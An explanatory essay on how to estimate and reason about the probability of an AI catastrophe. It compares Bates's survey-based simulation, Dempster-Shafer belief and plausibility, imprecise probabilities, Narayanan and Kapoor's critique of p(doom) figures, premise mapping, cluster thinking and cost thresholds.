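Deference also makes expert opinion less useful to everyone else. Suppose one researcher studies the question and arrives at 20%, and nine colleagues who trust her say 20% too. A survey would show ten experts agreeing, although only one had looked at the evidence. Surveyors could detect this by asking each person for two numbers, their final credence and the one they would have given without knowing anyone else's opinion.

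## Uncertainty about the probability itself

Two people can both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and react very differently to the same news. Suppose Anna thinks the risk is 5% however hard it is to align AI. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is very hard, in which case the risk is 41%, and a 90% chance that it isn't, in which case the risk is 1%. His overall risk estimate is 0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1% = 5%.

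If Anna and Ben had to bet today, they should accept the same odds. But suppose a large study concludes that alignment is very hard, and that this result was nine times as likely if alignment is very hard as if it isn't. Ben's credence that alignment is very hard rises from 10% to 50%, and his estimate of the risk rises from 5% to 21%. If the study had pointed the other way just as strongly, his estimate would have dropped to 1.5%. Anna's estimate stays at 5% in both cases.

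An assessor can show this difference by reporting second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the right probability is. Ben's is a distribution with two values, 41% and 1%. His estimate of the risk depends on how difficult alignment is, and he is unsure about that fact rather than about his own beliefs.

### How "Dissolving AI Risk" reached 1.6%

In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates (Froolow online) put a distribution on the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's six-step argument. His essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for the chance that AGI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, assuming someone builds it. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker whose central estimate was 15%.

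Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Because the contest's premise was that AGI would exist, he left out Carlsmith's feasibility step. He also added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AGI to do something catastrophic. For each question, he asked respondents to assume that the earlier steps had happened.

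| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to permanently disempower nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
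| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

To get from 18.7% to 1.6%, Bates ran a simulation:

1. For each step, pick one respondent's answer at random, so that the six answers usually come from different people.
2. Multiply the six answers.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Take the geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 products and convert it back to a probability.

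Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concludes that the risk is probably below 3%. He explains that one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. If four steps get 60% and the fifth gets 10%, the product is about 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain.

A version of the essay later won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, which had 135 entries. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft cautions that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries.

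The 1.6% figure depends heavily on the fourth step of the simulation. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 products is about 9.65%. A reader pointed out that this mean should equal the product of the ordinary means for the six questions, which can be calculated without a simulation. Bates checked and got 9.74%, and the small difference is probably due to missing survey answers. The 18.7% was higher because he had averaged the answers to each question using the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra influence to answers near 100%. Ordinary means give about 9.7% with or without the simulation, so Bates's low figure comes from how he averaged, and the added uncertainty has almost no effect on the mean.

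Mixing answers from different people also lowers the mean. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean product was about 17.3%, higher than with mixed answers, because people who gave one step a high probability tended to give other steps high probabilities too. One commenter imagined a forecaster who gives every step 10% and another who gives every step 99%. Their products are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we instead pick each step's answer at random from the two forecasters, the mean product is 2.6%, because most of the mixtures contain several answers of 10%.

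Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It is also sensitive to extreme answers. When he left them out at a commenter's suggestion, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

### Why the median falls and the mean doesn't

The MTAIR project studied the same effect by gradually widening the uncertainty around each of Carlsmith's six probabilities. The median of their product fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. The falling median seems paradoxical, because knowing less about a danger shouldn't make it smaller.

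For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. These probabilities can combine in four equally likely ways, and we can imagine 1,000 worlds for each.

| First step | Second step | Product | Catastrophes in 1,000 worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 90 |
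| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 810 |

The median product is 0.09, but catastrophe happens in 1,000 of the 4,000 worlds, so its probability is 25%. Someone who ignored the uncertainty and gave each step its average probability of 0.5 would also get 25%. The spread lowers the median but leaves the mean unchanged, because the rare high product offsets the low ones.

The general rule for two uncertain probabilities x and y is:

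mean of (x × y) = mean of x × mean of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance is zero if x and y are independent. It is positive if they tend to be high together, for example because they share a cause. If the two steps in the small case were either both 0.9 or both 0.1, with equal probability, the mean of the product would be 41% instead of 25%.

The effect on the median reverses if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several steps, as in Soares's account. If survival requires two such conditions to hold, its probability has a mean of 25% and a median of 9%, so the risk of catastrophe has a mean of 75% and a median of 91%. Someone who relied on medians would think that uncertainty made Carlsmith's argument less worrying and Soares's more worrying, although it leaves the mean unchanged in both cases. The reversal happens because the two models differ about which outcome requires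 several conditions to hold, so rewording one model would not cause it.

The mean is the right summary for a decision that depends on whether the catastrophe happens. Suppose insurance against the event in the small case costs $10 and pays $100. Buying it in all 4,000 worlds would cost $40,000 and pay out $100,000. A buyer who used the median of 9% would value each policy at $9 and turn it down, even though the average payout is $25.

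The rest of the distribution matters when someone can learn more before acting. Suppose a $30 repair would prevent a $100 loss. At a 25% risk, the expected loss is $25, so the repair isn't worth buying. But if an inspection could reveal which of the four combinations is real, the owner could buy the repair only when the risk is 81%. This would save an average of $81 − $30 = $51 in a quarter of cases, so the inspection is worth up to $12.75. If the owner knew that the risk was 25% in every case, the inspection would be worth nothing.

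Bates makes a similar point about a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. If houses wired by a bad electrician have a 50% risk and other houses have a 1% risk, the owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance or selling. Bates wants funders to put more effort into finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, and that advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure. He thinks the best question to investigate is whether AGI would disempower nearly everyone, since answers to it did a lot to separate his low-risk results from his high-risk ones.

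However, a spread of survey answers isn't the same as a set of possible worlds. Another commenter compared a respondent who thinks our survival depends on a coin flip in 2040 with one who thinks there is an even chance that alignment is very easy or very hard. Both would put the risk at 50%, and the simulation would treat them identically, but research on alignment could change only the second person's estimate. Many different distributions can also average to the same probability. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. A distribution is useful for planning only if it is clear which facts separate the high values from the low ones, and whether anyone can discover or change them.

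### Why the Fermi paradox is different

Bates took his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord use it to study why we see no sign of other civilizations in such a large galaxy. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet.

In the paper's simplified example, nine factors of 0.1 give each star a one in a billion chance of having a civilization. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would expect about 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 10^43. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely, the expected number would still be 100, but the chance of finding none would rise to about 21%. The average stays the same because a few possible galaxies have thousands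 of civilizations, while many others are empty.

In this case the uncertainty changes the answer, because the question is whether the number of civilizations is zero, and that depends on how likely the number is to be very low. Bates borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilizations or none. The average is 5 billion, but it would not be surprising to find none.

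If a fair coin flip set the risk of an AI catastrophe at either 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe would be the average, 18%. We use the average because we want to know whether the catastrophe will happen. The median would matter only for a different question, such as whether a perfectly informed forecaster would put the risk below 3%.

### Belief and Plausibility

Some critics think even a distribution over probabilities assumes too much knowledge. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that analysts should separate randomness from ignorance. The roll of a die is random, but someone who doesn't know what is printed on its sides is also ignorant of the possible outcomes. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about existential risks from AI is ignorance. For example, researchers can measure how often AI models recommend nuclear strikes in simulated crises, but those measurements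 don't show how often leaders would follow such advice.

Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes using two quantities from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the mathematician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. Plausibility is 4/6, because you know that only two sides are blank. If you assume that the unseen sides are like the seen ones, the probability is 1/3. Other assumptions give other probabilities, such as about 37% under Laplace's rule, which gives each unseen side a 2/5 chance of having a star. Belief and Plausibility don't depend on which assumption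 you make about the unseen sides.

For AI risk, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet that adds up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The next table shows how different triplets can give the same probability. The last two rows are Lohn's illustration of how sceptics and worried people could disagree.

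| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Sceptic: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried person: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

The first two triplets both give 25%, but the first expert has strong evidence on both sides and the second has almost none. In the last two rows, the sceptic and the worried person have the same Belief in catastrophe, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doesn't claim that real sceptics and worried people think like this. He expects the worried group to have a higher C and the sceptics a higher N. He suggests continuing to ask experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is on each side.

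Those questions are useful, but Lohn notes that, in Bayesian terms, the formula for turning a triplet into a probability implicitly treats ignorance as a prior of 50%. The second expert in the table reaches 25% because C is a third of N, which has the same effect as starting at 50% and updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The same evidence would take someone who started at 1% to 0.3%. An expert who knows almost nothing about a catastrophe therefore needs a prior, and 50% is a very high one.

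The formula also gives strange results when there is no evidence against a claim. Lohn suggests that some people who say "25%" may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], with moderate evidence for catastrophe and none against. The formula would turn this into a probability of 100%.

### Combining experts who conflict

Dempster-Shafer theory also has rules for combining experts who have independent evidence. Take one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If both are certain that otherwise there will be no catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. We multiply each part of the first triplet by each part of the second:

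- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other numbers by 1 − 0.29, so that they add up to 1 again. The result is [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

If the experts were partly ignorant, we would also multiply the parts they assigned to ignorance. The product of one expert's certainty about an outcome and the other's ignorance counts as support for that outcome. The table shows Lohn's results for three interpretations of the same 15% and 20%.

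| Interpretation | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, mostly depending on how the analyst interprets the part of each answer that the experts left unexplained. This supports Lohn's case for asking experts directly about their ignorance, since guessing it afterwards can change the result tenfold.

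The 4.2% figure relies on the same unstated prior as before. It comes from multiplying the experts' odds, which is correct only if both experts started at 50%. If they both started at 5%, Bayes' rule gives about 46%. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a form of pooling instead.

Dempster's rule is known to give implausible results when sources conflict strongly. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour and rules out the other's diagnosis. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, and it gets a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and rescales the remaining weight to 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

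Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.01% and treats nearly everything else as ignorance. This is more sensible, but it discards each doctor's strong opinion. Another solution is to allow for the chance that a doctor is wrong. If we treat each doctor as 90% reliable and count the other 10% as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about 47% for meningitis, 47% for concussion and 1% for a tumour.

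Bayes' rule would lead to the same mistake if we took both doctors' word that the other's diagnosis was impossible, so the problem isn't unique to Dempster-Shafer theory. Extreme certainty causes the mistake in both cases. Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can give varied and paradoxical results, which he calls an important shortcoming. He also accepts that analysts have had more practice estimating probabilities than estimating Belief and Plausibility.

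### Ranges, and acting on ignorance

A simpler way to express ignorance is to give a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 20%, without saying that any value in the range is more likely than another. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. To update it, we apply Bayes' rule to every value in the range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would change a range of 1% to 20% into a range of about 3% to 43%.

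The range is now wider in percentage points, even though the person has learned something. A range from 0% to 100% is worse because no evidence can move either end, so even a very cautious person has to rule out 0% and 100% before she considers the evidence.

The main Bayesian objection to giving a range instead of a single probability is that people still have to act. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and would prevent an AI accident that would cause a $100 million loss. The measure is worth buying if the probability of the accident without it is above 10%. A single estimate of 5% or 15% would settle the decision, but a range of 1% to 20% would not, because it includes values on both sides of 10%. The same is true of a Belief of 0.1% with a Plausibility of 99.7%.

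An extra rule can settle whether to buy the measure. A cautious company might plan for the highest probability in its range and buy it. Another might use the midpoint, 10.5%, which is barely high enough to justify buying. A third might act only on Belief and refuse. But each company behaves, at least in this decision, as if it had a probability above or below 10%. The Bayesian would say that the company should choose that probability openly, so that others can question it.

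A defender of ranges can reply that a precise probability may be just as arbitrary as the extra rule, and that a company which reports 1% to 20% is more honest about how little it knows. This is a good reason to publish the range, but the company can't make its decision from the range alone. It still has to decide, because the accident remains possible while it waits for better evidence.

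## Explicit models compared with informal judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify government restrictions on AI development. Such restrictions impose the government's judgement on everyone, including people who think the risk is negligible, whereas a company that buys a safety measure with its own money only has to convince itself that the risk is high enough.

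Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't mind academics and companies making such forecasts. But they think a democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose estimate leads to such limits must therefore be able to justify it to a sceptic. She could point to similar past cases, calculate from an accepted theory, or show that her earlier forecasts were accurate, but they argue that none of these works for AI.

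### The case against numbers

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the cases people compare with AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The thousandfold differences between Freitas-Groff's reference classes support their view, but the comparisons do provide some information. Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, points out that most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability. He adds that AI is still more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Such comparisons make a prior of 90% hard to defend, but they aren't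 precise enough to choose between 0.1% and 5%.

The lack of a theory is a stronger objection. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and how governments behave, and no comparable theory covers either. Carlsmith's six premises organise a person's judgements, but they don't replace the missing theory.

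The remaining basis for the estimates is the forecasters' own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' from almost zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to make its computers run faster. The complaint is still common. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) quoted the remark "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

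Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't reveal whether their gut feeling exaggerates the risk of a rare event. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only one forecast in a hundred. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for her log score to show that she is worse than a perfect forecaster who answers different questions.

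The number is so large because the rare events are mixed in with ordinary ones. We could test her on rare events alone. If she gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and her figures were right, there would be only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that none of them happened. A few hundred questions about unlikely bank failures could therefore show that she exaggerates such risks. They wouldn't show whether she exaggerates the risk from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that records give little help here, but for a different reason from the one they give.

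They also suspect that forecasters give high estimates to be safe, because the log score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens. But a forecaster who is unsure of the right probability gets her best expected score by reporting the mean of the possible values, which is what she should report anyway. Their worry about selection is more convincing. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting.

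### Replies and later statements

Alexander wrote his defence a few months before the critique, in response to people who think it is meaningless to give a probability for an event that can happen only once. He argues that words are too vague, since "very unlikely" describes both humans reaching Pluto by 2050 and humans reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then, even though the second would require overturning known physics.

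He also denies that a probability implies a certain amount of knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction. His best argument uses the example of Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. If they say that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using their number than by using a random one. The number is just as useful to someone who refuses to call it a probability.

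In their closing notes, Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about this. They object that these particular forecasts are unreliable. That objection also answers the charge in Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that they misunderstand the basics of Bayesian thinking. Alexander's argument shows that a probability of extinction is meaningful, but the trader trusts Samotsvety because of its record on settled questions, and nobody has a record on extinction.

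Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone who knew nothing at all about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks this claim, which has the usual problem with the principle of indifference, that the probability depends on how the possibilities are divided. But his argument depends little on the claim, because he adds that nobody is that ignorant.

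Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track whose predictions about AI progress come true. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept this for milestones such as test scores and economic effects, but such tracking doesn't help with predictions of extinction.

A reader's comment under the critique raises a bigger problem. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and they say such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can know this. They anticipate the objection by arguing that people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. That may be a good political principle, but it doesn't make an estimate of 0.01% any better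 supported than an estimate of 1%.

Both sides have since argued about how fast AI will change the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, and say they are stating a worldview rather than answering every counterargument. Alexander and his colleagues responded in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is "paradigmatic". Alexander's group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter.

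This prediction has a deadline, so it could serve as a crux, even though "paradigmatic" makes the dispute sound as if evidence couldn't settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably agree to forecast it because it is about a milestone, provided someone defined self-improvement clearly enough to judge the outcome.

### Testing arguments premise by premise

Philosophers often assess an argument without giving it a probability. They write out its premises and conclusion, check whether the conclusion follows, and look for reasons to doubt each premise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) does this for three arguments from newspapers, interviews and blog posts.

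One argument starts from the premise that AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness or malice. Since we have other reasons to reduce those failings, the argument goes, there is little need to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several researchers might create a danger together even if none of them was individually reckless. A defender could say that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the premise is trivially true and doesn't help us decide what to fix. Finding out which failings matter most may require studying takeovers.

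The method works well here because the problem is an ambiguous phrase, which giving the premise a probability might have hidden. It is less helpful with the argument that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, by refusing to build it, denying it weapons or switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances would work, because a superintelligence is by definition far better than humans at planning and persuasion. That reply relies heavily on the definition. The risk depends on how likely each safeguard is to work against the systems people actually build, and a verdict of "unconvincing" doesn't distinguish a 10% chance of failure from a 90% chance.

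An analysis can combine the two approaches. Cappelen and colleagues sorted the ways humanity could survive before putting rough numbers on them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh praises this method for giving a better breakdown of those ways. Readers can use the breakdown even if they reject all the numbers.

### Mapping where people disagree

A premise map shows where two arguments conflict without judging which is right. The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* makes these maps automatically from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two language models separately extract each speaker's premises, including unstated ones, and a third combines their answers. The software labels each premise by type, separating forecasts from current facts. It then compares optimists with pessimists and looks for "root" disagreements, which would remain if the others were resolved.

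For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. The software found three root disagreements between them: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies is relevant when there is no second chance.

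Across 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, the root disagreements were distributed like this:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

People rarely disagreed about the present state of AI, considering how often they talked about it. This fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the two sides have different expectations about how the world works. The software produced this result without weeks of meetings. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content, but they did not check the labelling of disagreements.

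The percentages also don't show which disagreements matter most. Two people might disagree about nine minor causal claims and one forecast, and the forecast could account for nearly all the difference in their credences. To find out, we would have to ask which premises are cruxes.

### Cluster thinking

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, compares two ways of making decisions. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, puts in her best guesses and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. She weights each perspective by how robust it is, meaning how likely its conclusion is to survive further investigation. A fragile argument therefore gets little weight even if its conclusion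 is dramatic.

Cluster thinking goes further than averaging probabilities, because it limits a fragile argument's influence on the decision as well as on the probability. Suppose a funder gives 10% weight to a fragile argument that catastrophe is certain, and the other perspectives put the risk near zero. Her average is about 10%. If she then multiplies it by the value of everyone's life, she will allocate all her money on the basis of that one argument.

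Karnofsky's main reason is that one wrong probability can invalidate a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson gave each of ten propositions a probability of 50–80% and concluded that signing up for cryonics was worthwhile. If the right figure for one of them is 1 in 100,000, the conclusion fails. Karnofsky also compares a person following a strange argument to someone who knows he is drunk and has just thought of a good reason to jump from a height. Such a person shouldn't rely on his own estimate of how drunk he is.

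Karnofsky acknowledges that cluster thinking has a drawback. He says he at first resisted several ideas that he now thinks are extremely important, including some people's views about the most worrying global catastrophic risks, and that he underestimated how much work had gone into them. He therefore recommends sequence thinking for exploring and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice. He also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because most people are too reluctant to depart from what seems normal.

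### The shrinkage formula

Karnofsky had earlier given a mathematical version of this caution in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose we already have a prior for how much good an action does, and someone gives us a new estimate. If both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives an average weighted by precision:

adjusted value = (m / s² + x / e²) / (1 / s² + 1 / e²)

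Here m and s are the prior's mean and standard deviation, x is the new estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose typical actions have a mean value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a grant has a value of 10. If the standard deviation of the estimate's error is also 1, the adjusted value is 10/2 = 5. If it is 10, the adjusted value is 0.1/1.01, or about 0.1, so the rough estimate has almost no effect.

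Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses a related reason for caution. Someone who compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if the estimates are right on average. But Coverage Critic thinks it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities, which would be an objection to the formula as well.

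Toby Ord, whose formula for hidden flaws has the same purpose, agreed in a comment that rough estimates need adjusting but objected to using a bell curve as the prior. With a standard deviation of 1, the curve gives an action less than a 1 in 10^23 chance of a true value above 10, which practically rules out an extraordinary grant before anyone has evaluated it. A prior that allows for rare, extremely valuable actions would shrink the estimate less. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) replies that the shape of the curve isn't essential, because an extremely uncertain estimate will barely change any reasonably informative prior. That seems right for such estimates, but the shape matters for moderately uncertain ones.

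Karnofsky's formula adjusts the value of an action, such as a donation. It would be a mistake to use it to shrink a 10% probability of catastrophe towards zero because the probability is uncertain, and Karnofsky says he doesn't recommend this. A highly uncertain probability may still be high. Karnofsky has long considered reducing catastrophic risks a promising cause, and one of the rules he trusts is to take precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of.

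### How high a risk has to be before it matters

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that we may not need a precise estimate, because the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while their engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

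For AI, Price suggests a limit based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Almost every published estimate is far above this. The sceptics' median of 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's study is 12,000 times as high, and even Thorstad's 0.00002% is twice as high. On this view, anyone who dismisses the risk has to be extraordinarily confident.

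The comparison is rough, because a flight happens once while the risk from AI builds up over decades. Price answers the objection that tiny probabilities could justify anything by saying that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but this reply relies on the same estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Still, the argument requires only a very weak claim about the risk, and it would hold even if all the experts' estimates were a thousand times too high.

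Deciding that a risk deserves attention is different from deciding what to do about it. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and we value the loss at $100 trillion, about one year of the world's economic output. The measure is worth its cost if:

probability of catastrophe > cost / (0.1 × $100 trillion)

A $1 billion research programme is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.01%, so both the sceptics and the concerned group should support it. A restriction that costs $1 trillion is worth it only if the risk is above 10%, so the concerned group, at 20%, should support it and the sceptics should oppose it. Price is therefore right that a rough threshold is enough to judge cheap measures, but the case for expensive ones depends, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, on probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely.

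This is a reason to work out the threshold before arguing about the probability. A member of the MTAIR project recommends the same order in a comment on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, arguing that p(doom) matters only for specific decisions. The calculation still needs an estimate of how much the measure would reduce the risk. If a restriction would make AI more dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, no value of p(doom) would justify it.

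### Whether explicit methods improve accuracy

Research on forecasting gives some support for splitting a question into parts. In a 2001 review, Donald MacGregor concluded that splitting helps most when people are very unsure of a quantity, and can make their estimates worse when they already know it fairly well. It works when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. That may be true of the early steps towards an AI catastrophe, but it is doubtful for the step where AI systems defeat humanity.

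Splitting a question into a list of possibilities also makes people overlook whatever the list omits. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked how likely each was. When major categories were removed from the list, both ordinary people and experienced mechanics raised their estimates for "all other problems" by far too little. The same problem probably affects estimates of AI risk, where nobody knows the full list of possibilities.

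Some evidence also supports explicit updating. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that a short course in probabilistic reasoning improved people's forecasts of world events. They assigned people to the course at random, so the improvement can't be explained by keener forecasters choosing to take it. But the course taught several techniques, so explicit updating may not account for all of the improvement. In 2020, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who made frequent, small updates were more accurate than those who made large ones. That could partly be because careful people update more often. Alexander also cites research showing that superforecasters' precision, such as saying 23% instead of 20%, makes their forecasts more accurate.

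All of these studies used questions whose answers were already known or arrived fairly soon, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes and researchers could tell which methods worked. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training helps with geopolitics but argue that it can't help when there is little evidence. Training might still prevent some errors, such as giving a narrow outcome a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. But avoiding contradictions doesn't make an estimate accurate, since either 0.1% or 50% could be consistent with a forecaster's other estimates.

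Forecasters can get some feedback from smaller events. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about financial losses from cybercrime and the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Good forecasts on these questions would be a reason to trust a forecaster about the early effects of AI, but a weaker reason to trust the same forecaster about extinction.

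### Choosing a method

| Method | Can others check it? | Main source of bias | Cost | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | Yes, one input at a time | Adjusting inputs until the answer feels right | Hours to weeks | A guess looks like a measurement |
| Testing premises | Yes, one premise at a time | Choosing weak versions of arguments | Moderate for each argument | A failed argument seems to prove the opposite |
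| Premise map | Partly | Unrepresentative speakers | Low once the software exists | The most common disagreement seems the most important |
| Cluster thinking | Hardly | Preferring what seems normal | Low | Refusing to act looks like believing the risk is low |
| Rough threshold | Yes | Choosing a convenient threshold | Low | "Worth attention" sounds like "likely" |

An explicit model, such as MTAIR's, is most useful for finding out why two people disagree. It gives less protection against bias than its appearance suggests. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes a model with 11 steps that gave a risk of about 37.5%. The author thought this was far too high, adjusted it for various biases, and got 3.38%. The adjustments changed the odds as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1/17 would. A year later the estimate was 17.42%. Because the adjustments were published, other people can question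 them, which they couldn't do with an unexplained intuitive estimate.

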